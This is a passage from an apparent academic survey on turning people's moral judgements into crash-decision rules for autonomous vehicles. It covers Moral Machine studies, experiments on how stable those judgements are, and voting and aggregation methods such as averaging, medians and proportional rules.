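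$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(m_k-p_k\right)^2}$$

where $m_k$ is the model's effect for attribute $k$ and $p_k$ is the effect among people. Larger models came closer, with a tenfold increase in size reducing the distance by about 21%.

Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better alignment with human preferences, which is literally true. But as a measure of good judgement, distance has the fault that LaCroix describes. A model that gave age no weight, as Germany's ethics commission recommended, would be at least 0.49 from the human average, however well it matched on everything else. Refusing to favour executives over homeless people would increase the distance further.

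Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, compared people's answers with those of three language models told to play people of a certain age, income, religion or political outlook. Among the human respondents, all nine preferences kept the same direction in each of 14 groups, and conservatives and progressives answered alike. The models' answers varied much more between roles. GPT-4o, which came closest to people overall, shifted most with politics, and in its progressive role it reversed the preference for sparing people of higher status. A developer who used simulated respondents instead of a new survey would therefore have found a political divide that is absent from the human answers.

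## Controlled experiments on how stable the judgements are

An engineer who builds a vehicle's objective from people's judgements has to assume that the judgements are stable. If people answer differently when someone rewords the question, adds an option or asks again a week later, it is unclear which answer the vehicle should follow. Several research groups have tested this assumption, some by changing one part of the question at a time and others by repeating the question unchanged.

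### An option to treat people equally

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray tested their objection to the Moral Machine's forced choices by asking people directly how self-driving cars should be programmed. Their samples were chosen to resemble the American and British populations, and 2,352 people remained after they dropped 647 who failed attention checks. One question was whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. About half the participants, picked at random, had only those two options. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

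In the group that had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups should have held much the same views. Nearly everyone who saved women therefore did not want a car to consider gender. Apparently such people lean the same way when forced to choose, rather than clicking at random. A preference model fitted to their answers would learn a strong preference for saving women that hardly any of them want a car to act on.

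In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They doubted that so many people would choose a car that "indiscriminately" kills children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, their third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On gender, 92.6% still chose this option, as did 88.8% on fitness and 84.7% on social status. But 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law, and Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

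They also released previously unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. After 13 dilemmas, users could set a slider for each attribute, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave 585,531 sets of answers.

| Attribute | Most common slider setting | Most common answer to Bigman and Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Spare more people | Spare more people |
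| Age | Spare the younger | Treat equally (about 80%) |
| Law | Spare those crossing legally | Treat equally in the first wording, spare the law-abiding in the second |
| Social status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Gender | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fitness | Treat equally | Treat equally |

A designer could fairly conclude that the public wants cars to count people and to ignore status, gender and fitness. The answers on age and law depend on the method. The slider results can't settle these differences impartially, because each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the forced choices they had just made, and because the users had chosen to visit the site. Bigman and Gray's third study comes closest to the decision a regulator would face. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that considered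 features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal features.

### Probability against severity

The outcomes in all these questions were certain. Krügel and Uhl added stated probabilities in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022). They gave each of 1,011 Americans a single dilemma. Krügel reports the results in his doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024).

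In the standard trolley case, 92% of participants would divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, 91% would. Some critics of trolley experiments had expected judgements to change abruptly once outcomes became uncertain, but these did not. A second study raised the five people's chance of escape to 20%, 50% and 80%. Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually, and was still 49% when the chance of escape was 80%.

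The third study moved the choice to a road. An empty self-driving car approached a narrowing and had to put either five road workers or a single worker at risk. The risk to the single worker was always 1%. If an accident kills everyone on that side, the sum of expected harms and the maximin rule give different instructions:

| Risk to each of the five | Expected deaths, group | Expected deaths, single worker | The sum endangers | Maximin endangers |
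|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.050 | 0.010 | the one | either |
| 0.8% | 0.040 | 0.010 | the one | the five |
| 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.010 | the one | the five |
| 0.2% | 0.010 | 0.010 | either | the five |

When the risks were equal, 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker rather than the group of five. As the risk to the group fell, their answers changed almost as they had in the trolley study, where opinion divided evenly when expected deaths were equal. Unlike the Moral Machine's answers, these can distinguish between the sum and maximin, and they support the sum. They are also evidence against programming a car simply to minimise the chance of a collision, since such a car would have steered towards the five in every case but the first.

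The results even say something about rules between the sum and the maximum, which raise each person's risk to a power $k$ before adding. If $q$ is the risk to each of the five as a fraction of the risk to the single person, such a rule is indifferent when

$$5q^k=1,\qquad\text{that is, } q=5^{-1/k}$$

With $k=1$, the plain sum, the switch comes at $q=0.2$, and with $k=2$ at about 0.45. Participants split evenly near 0.2, so on average they gave little or no extra weight to larger individual risks. Each participant saw only one scenario, so nobody knows whether any individual follows such a formula. The sample was also American.

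A larger study suggests that people in other countries show the same pattern. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) had nearly 11,000 people in eight countries adjust the sideways position of an automated car in traffic. Most balanced the probability of an accident against its severity, and the countries differed very little. The differences between the Moral Machine's clusters of countries may therefore matter less for everyday risks than for choices between kinds of victim.

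Real software will often lack a good estimate of the probabilities. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) compared situations of risk, where people know the probabilities, with situations of uncertainty, where they don't. The car could either brake and stay in its lane or swerve, according to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* Across two studies with 1,638 participants, people preferred staying in the lane as a default.

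Moral Machine users cared little about staying on course, probably because they knew exactly what harm each course would cause. People who don't know this have more reason to act in ways other road users can predict. If that is right, the public's answers describe a two-part objective: minimise expected harm where the estimates are good, and brake in the lane where they are not. Someone would still have to decide how good an estimate must be for the car to act on it.

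### Choosing from the driver's seat

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) argue in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that moral judgements vary so much with context that a model for cars should copy decisions people make in a car. At the University of Osnabrück in Germany, they used headsets to put participants at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles, drawn at random from objects, animals and people, appeared in the two lanes ahead, and the participant chose which to hit. Each person made nine choices per condition, and the researchers varied how long participants had to decide.

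Sütfeld and colleagues pooled the choices and fitted several models. One of them gives every obstacle $a$ a single number $v_a$, which they interpret as its value of life, and predicts choices from the difference:

$$P(\text{spare } a \text{ rather than } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_a-v_b)}}$$

A difference of 2 means that people spare $a$ about 88% of the time. A comparison model had a separate parameter for every pair of obstacles, so ten obstacles would require 45 parameters instead of ten. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that models with a single scale are well suited to describing such choices. Because they pooled everyone's answers, the scale describes the group as a whole and may not describe any individual driver.

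An engineer cannot turn the fitted values into a cost function simply by multiplying them by probabilities, because the scale has no fixed zero point. Sütfeld and colleagues ask how a car should choose between killing a dog almost certainly and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. Suppose the fitted values are 6 for a person and 2 for a dog. The expected severity is then $0.05\times 6=0.3$ for the person and about 2 for the dog, so the car spares the dog. Subtracting 1.9 from both values leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the values. But the expected severity becomes $0.05\times 4.1=0.205$ for the person and about 0.1 for the dog, so the car hits the dog. Choices that involve probabilities, like those in Krügel and Uhl's studies, could fix the zero point, which choices between certain collisions leave undetermined.

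Severe time pressure made the participants' choices less consistent. Sütfeld and colleagues take this as an argument for letting algorithms decide, since designers can deliberate at length about a rule that the car applies in milliseconds. The argument is sound, but it weakens their case for copying decisions made in the same context, because time pressure is part of a driver's context and seems to make the decisions worse.

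Two other experiments with short time limits had very different results from each other. In a virtual-reality study by Skulmowski and colleagues, which Sütfeld and colleagues describe, participants in a trolley's cockpit had 2.5 seconds and saved the larger group in 96% of trials. In a driving study by Samuel and colleagues (2020), participants had about 2 seconds, and 43% made the utilitarian choice while 57% did nothing. Much of the gap is probably due to the design, because Skulmowski and colleagues blocked the middle track, so their participants had to steer one way or the other.

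*Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a simulator study that cites Samuel's results, suggests that hurried drivers may not fully take in the scene, or may act on reflexes such as turning right. A system trained on recordings of emergencies would learn these reflexes along with any moral choices.

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) ran a second, similar experiment at Osnabrück, with two lanes and human-like figures among the obstacles. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*. This agrees with the lane-narrowing results, although the choice of which obstacle to hit again involved no stated probabilities.

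Using virtual reality instead of text may change people's decisions less than one would expect. *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) compares the two in two studies of traffic dilemmas and reports only minor shifts in decisions, although participants found it easier to put themselves into the virtual scenes (5.1 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). The footbridge case is an exception. According to Sütfeld and colleagues, Francis and colleagues found that about 10% of people who read the case would push the man, while up to 70% did so in virtual reality. Choosing a lane doesn't involve physically attacking someone, which may be why the medium affects traffic dilemmas less. Cheap text surveys therefore seem acceptable for studying lane choices, provided that the questions are the right ones.

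### The same question on ten days

People can also change their minds when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs, three easy and three hard, appeared in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

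In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their own more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50%. Stability was over 99% on the easy pairs. On the hard ones it averaged 86% to 88%, individuals ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. The average and spread for the hard pairs suggest that two answers from the same person to the same question would differ about one time in five, which a survey that asks each question only once cannot detect.

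Boerstler and colleagues looked for causes of the instability. They fitted each person's choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the value-of-life formula but scores each patient by a weighted sum of features. The smaller the gap between two patients' scores, the less stable the answers to hard pairs (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability). The number of differences between the patients explained little. Haste was not a cause, since on one hard pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

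They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people on about 74%, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because even models trained on a simulated participant who perfectly applied one fixed rule agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs. People's inconsistency therefore accounts for about 7 to 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between two models of the same person.

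The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. In the larger experiment, only 35% of those recruited answered all 600 questions, and people patient enough to finish may judge more consistently than most.

Interviews help explain what happens in the close cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans to explain how they would allocate kidneys. On two pairs of patients taken from the earlier experiments, participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8. Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some thought more information about the patients might change their decisions.

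Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several then counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Such a person ignores the difference between one year and three but cares a lot about the difference between three and five, while a weighted sum has to treat the two differences alike. Others considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, ignored small differences, or used a feature only to break ties.

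People do not always describe their reasoning accurately, and 20 interviews cannot show how common each rule is. The interviews do show why a formula can predict most of a person's choices and still be wrong about their reasons. Someone judging crashes might likewise regard any impact at walking pace as negligible and any impact at 80 km/h as fatal, and a constant weight per km/h would misrepresent both judgements. A more flexible model could learn these thresholds, but it would require more answers from each person.

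### Noise, missing context and indecision

Boerstler and colleagues warn that choices about vehicles may be more or less stable than choices about kidneys. Their participants read a list of facts and had time to think, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over, but the general pattern probably will. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their judgement when they met the same trolley-like dilemma again. Designers of a crash rule most need people's judgements when the paths are close, because almost any formula will pick a path that is plainly less harmful. If people waver mainly over close cases, those judgements are also the least reliable.

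How an engineer should handle unstable answers depends on why they are unstable. The answers may be noisy, meaning that the person has a settled view but attention, mood or a reflex sometimes produces the other answer. In that case, the engineer can ask more often. If someone gives their settled answer 86% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers matches it about 98% of the time. Preference models already allow for some noise, so the training target can stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice in the kidney study, and participants went back to fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs, so simple slips explain little of the instability there.

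Answers also shift when the question leaves out something people care about, or includes something they would rather ignore. The equal-treatment option is one example, and Krügel reports another from an experiment with 1,138 Americans. In some versions of a dilemma, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident if it hit one side but not if it hit the other. This did not affect who would die, but it substantially changed which side people wanted the car to endanger.

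Collecting more answers here only makes the answer to the wrong question more precise. The engineer has to add the missing fact to the model's inputs or remove it from the choice. If the car stops after every collision, for instance, people have no reason to prefer one victim on that ground. The equal-treatment option has no technical remedy, so someone has to decide which version of the question should supply the answers the car follows.

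The remaining possibility is that people are undecided or think both outcomes equally acceptable. Then there is no settled answer to learn, but a forced choice records one anyway. In one of the hard kidney pairs, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient. A Bradley–Terry model would give that patient a score only about 0.12 higher, but a system that always picks the higher score would choose that patient every time.

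Indecision and noise both produce more reversals in close cases, so researchers can't distinguish them using the kidney data. For driving, they could do so by repeating the same dilemmas with and without an "either is acceptable" option and recording how confident people are. Undecided people should choose that option much more often than people with a settled view.

Where indecision is common, the training target should include it. Boerstler and colleagues cite work on models that predict when a person has no preference. A vehicle could use such a model to rule out the manoeuvres that people clearly reject, then choose among the rest by another criterion, such as the smallest total harm. But they note that in kidney allocation, the patients are not indifferent even if the person deciding is. A cyclist and a pedestrian are not indifferent about which of them is hit either, so the tie-breaking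 criterion needs its own justification, which both could accept.

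## Turning people's answers into a decision rule

Surveys and experiments give a designer millions of answers from people who disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. But a vehicle must choose one of a few paths within a fraction of a second, in a scene that no respondent judged. The designer therefore has to build a model that extends people's answers to new scenes, then decide how to combine conflicting views, a step called aggregation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, was the first complete proposal for doing both.

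### Four steps from answers to a choice

The system works as follows:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. Noothigattu's team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine website, about 14 each.
2. An algorithm fits a model to each voter. The model predicts which of any two outcomes the voter would prefer, including outcomes the voter never saw.
3. The designers average all these models into one.
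4. In an emergency, the car scores its options with the averaged model and takes the one with the highest score.

The system averages the 1.3 million models in advance because a car has no time to run them all. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the last step only when every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle the choice. They also hope to add ethical principles over time and use the public's answer only where those principles give none. The system passes the test of coverage because it can score any option that its features describe.

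It describes each outcome by 23 numbers: the count of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a weight for every number. The outcome's average utility for that voter, written $\mu$, is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Utility here means only a preference score.

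People do not always answer the same question alike, so the model adds random noise to each utility. In the version that Noothigattu's team chose, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the noise follows a bell curve of the same width for every outcome. The probability that a voter prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi(\mu_a-\mu_b)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Two outcomes with equal utility split a voter's answers 50–50. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.25, and a 90% preference to a gap of about 1.28. Suppose, with invented weights, that a voter assigns −0.4 to each adult killed and −0.7 to each child killed. Killing two adults scores −0.8 and killing one child −0.7, so the gap is 0.1 and this voter would sacrifice the child about 54% of the time. The fitting algorithm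 looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

### Why the voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if a population's preferences follow a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the highest average utility wins, or ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike and is monotonic and neutral. A rule is monotonic if a winner still wins when some voters move it up their rankings, and neutral if the names of the options do not affect the result. The Borda count meets these conditions, as does plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins. Under this model, a designer therefore does not have to defend the choice of one such rule over another, as would normally be necessary because voting rules can disagree about the winner.

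The proof compares rankings that differ only in that two options, $a$ and $b$, are swapped. If $a$ has a higher average utility than $b$, any ranking that places $a$ above $b$ is at least as common as the swapped one, because the noise is the same for both options.

Suppose some rule elected $b$ and not $a$. Wherever a ranking with $a$ above $b$ is more common than the same ranking with the two swapped, swap $a$ and $b$ in the extra copies. Each swap moves $b$ up and $a$ down, so a monotonic rule must still elect $b$ and not $a$. But the new set of rankings is the old one with the names $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so a neutral rule must now elect $a$. This is a contradiction, so none of these rules can elect $b$ without also electing $a$.

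Unlike the Borda count, the averaged model is also unaffected by how many nearly identical paths the planner samples, because each path's score depends only on its own features.

The theorem assumes that one set of utilities plus noise describes everybody. But each of the 1.3 million voters has a separate set of weights, so the theorem applies only after these have been averaged into one. Suppose two voters favour $a$ by a gap of 1 each, and a third favours $b$ by 2.5. The average gap is about 0.17 in favour of $b$, so the system chooses $b$, and the voting rules agree only because they are applied to the average. Yet the first two voters would each choose $a$ 84% of the time and the third 0.6% of the time, which gives $a$ about 56% of the votes. A majority vote among the three would also elect $a$.

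The third voter wins because their gap is larger, and a voter gets a large gap by answering very consistently. That person may care more than the others, or may just have fewer second thoughts.

### What the accuracy figures cover

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they had set. They checked how often the fitted and true weights produced the same winner among five options.

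| Simulated setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters, 10 features | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 voters, 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

More voters improve accuracy because errors in their models partly cancel, and more features reduce it because each voter's answers have to determine more weights. In a separate test of the averaging step, which used the true weights, the averaged model found the right winner in up to 93.9% of cases.

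With the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same option as a Borda vote among the fitted voter models in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only how much agreement is lost by averaging, assuming the voter models are correct, and not how often the system matches public opinion. Noothigattu's team acknowledge that they could not repeat the test of the learning step, because nobody knows which option the 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively.

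The real data are also thinnest at the learning step. Each voter gave about 14 answers, fewer than in any of the simulations, and the model has 23 weights to fit. Some set of weights will usually reproduce all 14 answers, and doubling those weights makes the same answers even more probable. In that case, the answers put no upper limit on the size of a voter's weights, even though voters with larger weights count more in the average. Noothigattu's team expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out across voters. Random errors should cancel out, but an error that affects most voters in the same direction would remain.

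The obvious remedy is to ask each person more questions. When some of the same researchers worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh, many of the few dozen voters compared up to 100 pairs of recipient organisations, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reuses the Moral Machine data but keeps only respondents who gave between 100 and 500 answers. That should give much better individual models, though people who choose to judge a hundred imaginary crashes are even less typical than the website's users as a whole.

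### Learning about individuals from their group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a way to get more out of few answers. They first translated the website's characters into more abstract features, such as "female", "old" or "doctor", so that an answer about a female doctor also provides evidence about women and about doctors. They then treated each respondent as a member of a group, such as a country. Person $i$'s weights $w_i$ come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average $w^g$:

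$$w_i\sim\text{Normal}(w^g,\Sigma^g)$$

The term $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ on each feature and which preferences go together. If people who favour infants also tend to favour pregnant women, an answer about one shifts the estimates for both. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the group's norm and the individuals' weights together, so each informs the other.

Kim and colleagues tested the model by drawing samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, fitting it to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew, but those of a comparison model did not, because it predicted each person's answers only from that person's earlier ones.

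The gain in accuracy has a cost for dissenters. Suppose, in a simplified version with one feature, that a group's average weight is 1 and the variance between members is 0.25. One member's few answers point to a weight of −0.5, but with a sampling variance of 1. The model combines the two figures in inverse proportion to their variances:

$$\frac{4\times 1+1\times(-0.5)}{4+1}=0.7$$

The dissenter now appears as a supporter of the group's norm. Such corrections are right on average, because an unusual set of eight answers more often reflects noise than conviction. But if each person's model were then used to cast a vote, real dissenters would be counted on the side they oppose. Averaging is less affected, because pulling individuals towards the group's mean leaves that mean roughly unchanged. Whoever defines the groups also influences the result. If a cyclist is grouped with others from her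 country, for example, her model is pulled towards those of the country's drivers.

Later work also tried to improve the simple weighted sum. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses machine learning to refine a model of the Moral Machine answers step by step, while keeping the model simple enough to explain people's decisions.

### What a fitted utility measures

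Kim and colleagues also compared their model's predictions with the response times of 1,727 Americans. People took longer to answer dilemmas where the prediction was close to 50–50 than those where it was far from it. This supports reading the gap between two utilities as a measure of how clear a choice is to the people making it, which is different from how much is at stake.

Noothigattu and colleagues make a related criticism of a system for allocating kidneys that Freedman and colleagues developed at about the same time. That system gave each type of patient a weight such that

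$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{w_a}{w_a+w_b}$$

and then used the weights as the value to society of treating each patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large. But the nine is only the odds of getting one answer rather than the other. It does not mean that a young life is worth nine old ones. A car that took it that way would kill eight elderly people to save one young person, although everybody who favours the young in a one-to-one choice might refuse. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model the same 90% appears as a gap of 1.28, and no ratio of nine appears at all.

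The scale measures agreement, either among people or between one person's answers at different times. Near-unanimous agreement about a trivial matter therefore produces a larger gap than divided opinion about a grave one. Suppose 99% of people would rather not dent a parked car, all else being equal, and 75% would spare a child rather than an adult. The gaps are 2.33 and 0.67. A designer who fitted these two preferences separately and added them up would build a car that hits a child instead of an adult to avoid denting a parked car.

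A survey that asked people to choose between the child and the parked car would expose the mistake, and the algorithm would have to lower the weight on the dent. Even then, no single weight could fit all the answers, because people use the dent only to break ties, as some interviewees in the kidney study did with minor features.

Direct questions about trade-offs work better for weighing numbers of people. If respondents split evenly between sparing one young person and sparing two old people, their exchange rate at that point is two to one, and the weights of a well-fitted linear model reproduce it. The Moral Machine's randomly mixed groups provide some evidence of this kind. The rate still compares deaths that are certain to happen, and knowing where opinion divides cannot establish that the rate is fair to old people.

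### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens to people with minority views when a system averages everyone's weights. They treat each person's list of weights as an arrow, called a preference vector. Two people agree about every pair of options if their arrows point the same way, and about none if the arrows point in opposite directions. If the arrows are $\theta$ degrees apart, the two people disagree about $\theta/180$ of all pairs, provided that the differences between options are spread evenly in all directions.

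Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same vector. All vectors are equally long, so nobody gains influence by answering more consistently. If 30% of people belong to the minority, the averaged vector tilts away from the majority's vector by an angle $\delta$, where

$$\tan\delta=\frac{0.3\sin\theta}{0.7+0.3\cos\theta}$$

The averaged vector lies between the other two, so it never overrules a view that both groups share. The minority wins a dispute when the averaged vector disagrees with the majority's, so its share of disputes is $\delta/\theta$. At 90 degrees, $\tan\delta=0.3/0.7\approx 0.429$, so $\delta$ is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins $23.2/90$, about 26% of disputes. At 150 degrees, $\tan\delta\approx 0.15/0.440\approx 0.341$, so $\delta$ is 18.8 degrees and the share falls to about 13%. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

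| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Tilt towards the minority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4% |

If a decision rule averages people's weight vectors, a minority that mostly agrees with everyone else wins nearly its proportional share of the few disputed cases, but a minority that disagrees about almost everything wins only a very small share. Most of the (second) minority's weights cancel against part of the majority's, so the average still points in nearly the same direction as the majority's vector.

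Averaging still serves the minority better than a majority vote on each case, in which 30% of voters who always disagreed with the other 70% would lose every time. With averaging, the minority wins when its preference is strong enough relative to the majority's. For example, if pedestrians care a lot about some manoeuvre and drivers are almost indifferent, the pedestrians' view prevails.

So far everyone has reported their true views. Feffer and colleagues then ask what happens if people exaggerate because they know their reports will set the rule. The majority can always cancel the minority's influence. Suppose a 30% minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, which is the most effective pull available to it. The majority can then report a vector tilted 25.4 degrees the other way. The sideways pulls cancel, since $0.7\times\sin 25.4°\approx 0.3$, and the average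 points where the majority wanted.

An outcome is stable if neither group could do better by changing its report. Feffer's team prove that in this model a stable outcome exists only when the angle between the groups' true vectors is below a threshold, which is about 154.6 degrees for a minority of 30%. They also prove that the majority wins every dispute in a stable outcome, so at 150 degrees strategic reporting reduces the share of disputes this minority wins from 13% to zero. Above the threshold, each group always has a reason to change its report again.

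How serious this is for vehicles depends on how the survey is used. Visitors to a website had little reason to misreport their views on hypothetical dilemmas. If a regulator announced that the answers would decide whom cars endanger, drivers' associations and cycling groups would have a clear reason to coach their members. Feffer's team argue informally that people don't need to coordinate if they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. In the original voting system, where vectors differ in length, a campaign could gain further influence just by teaching supporters to answer with perfect consistency.

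The model is deliberately simple, assuming that groups are uniform and that choices between paths are spread evenly in all directions. Neither is true in reality, so the percentages would differ on the road. But averaging makes opposed weights cancel, and Feffer's team reasonably expect this to persist in more complicated populations.

### Medians and lotteries

A designer who wants to avoid these problems can combine the voters' weights differently. For a truthful minority of 30% at an angle of 150 degrees, the main alternatives compare as follows:

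| Rule | Disputes the minority wins | Can misreporting pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 13% | Yes |
| Median of each weight | None | Not for an individual |
| Geometric median | None | Sometimes |
| Random dictatorship | 30% on average | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | 30% | Sometimes |

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately, while the geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the voters' vectors. Both are attractive because they resist extreme reports, but when more than half the voters have the same vector, both return that vector.

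Taking the median of each weight can also overturn a unanimous judgement. For example, three voters might be deciding whether a car should spare its passenger or spare a pedestrian, a cyclist and a motorcyclist. Each voter gives the passenger a weight of 4, one of the people outside a weight of 5, and the other two a weight of 1 each. If each voter gives the 5 to a different person, they all score the group outside at 7 and the passenger at 4, so they would all spare the group. But the median weight for each person outside is 1, for a total of 3, so a car following the median rule would spare the passenger.

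This rule violates Pareto optimality, the condition that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule should rank that option higher. Averaging people's scores satisfies the condition, because if everyone scores one option above another, its average score is higher too. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), many other aggregation rules violate it, including the standard procedure in RLHF, which fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. This is a serious objection to pooling the answers before modelling individual people.

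Under random dictatorship, a lottery picks one person and that person's preferences decide. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then it alone decides the outcome. With a new draw for every crash, a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. If the whole fleet uses a single draw, the minority has a 30% chance of winning all of them.

Feffer and colleagues accept that the method solves the problems they found with averaging, but report that economists have long considered it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody except the person drawn. A more specific objection for vehicles is that some respondents would spare executives before homeless people, and a lottery would occasionally let one of those respondents decide. Removing such preferences beforehand would help, but the draw would then no longer be among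 people's full views.

### Proportional rules over many decisions

A fleet makes many decisions, so a rule can give each group its share of them without a lottery. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study rules that aim for this in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. Roughly, if 30% of voters support a common option in every round, the rule should choose an option they support in at least 30% of the rounds.

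The Method of Equal Shares uses imaginary money to give groups of voters influence in proportion to their size. Every voter starts with the same budget, each decision has a fixed price, and only supporters of the winning option pay for it. With ten voters and ten disputed cases, each voter has 1 unit and each decision costs 1 unit. Seven voters who always agree can pay for seven decisions before their money runs out. The other three voters can then pay for the remaining three.

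Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted a model to each of 197 countries and treated the models as voters in 100 rounds with 100 options each. They also trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. The combined model chose the same option as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84% of rounds. The five rules designed for proportionality spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries and left the least satisfied quarter better off. Training one model on balanced data therefore comes close to following the most popular view in every decision, rather than producing a balanced compromise.

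Chandak's team selected the options in this test for high disagreement, because the countries usually had very similar preferences among options drawn at random. The method of aggregation might therefore make little difference between countries in most crashes. The team adds that its results do not show that such models are ready for use.

Applying a proportional rule crash by crash would be hard to defend. The fleet would need a shared record of earlier crashes to determine whose preferences should prevail in the next one, and two identical accidents could end differently because of that record. A cyclist could fairly object to being hit because people who favour cyclists had used up their budget. The Method of Equal Shares also requires the number of decisions to be known in advance. Sequential Phragmén, another proportional rule, does not, but it would still make the outcome of one crash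 depend on others.

These rules suit the drafting stage much better. Regulators could list a hundred standard types of accident, use a proportional rule to decide all of them at once, and have every car follow the resulting list. Proportional Approval Voting, which offers the strongest guarantees of the three main rules in the study, becomes usable at this stage because all the decisions are known beforehand. However, no proportional rule can fully prevent strategic voting, so organised groups would still have some reason to misreport their judgements.

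A fixed set of weights can be proportional as well. In Feffer's two-group model, when the groups' vectors are 150 degrees apart, averaging produces a vector 18.8 degrees from the majority's. A vector tilted 45 degrees instead would decide $45/150$, or 30%, of disputes in the minority's favour. Cars would not need to keep a record, and identical crashes would end the same way. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) develops a linear ranking rule of this general kind for repeated decisions, and its test data include one set of Moral Machine weights for each of 137 countries. Finding a suitable direction is much harder with many groups and many features than in a plane.

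### Ruling options out

Aggregation can also be used only to rule options out. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should refuse to permit, and leave the choice among the rest to a later stage. Each voter ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. Under their basic veto rule, a group of 30% of voters can block an option if each of them finds it unacceptable and prefers more than 70% of the options to it. A minority can therefore block the policies it considers worst, but cannot impose its favourite.

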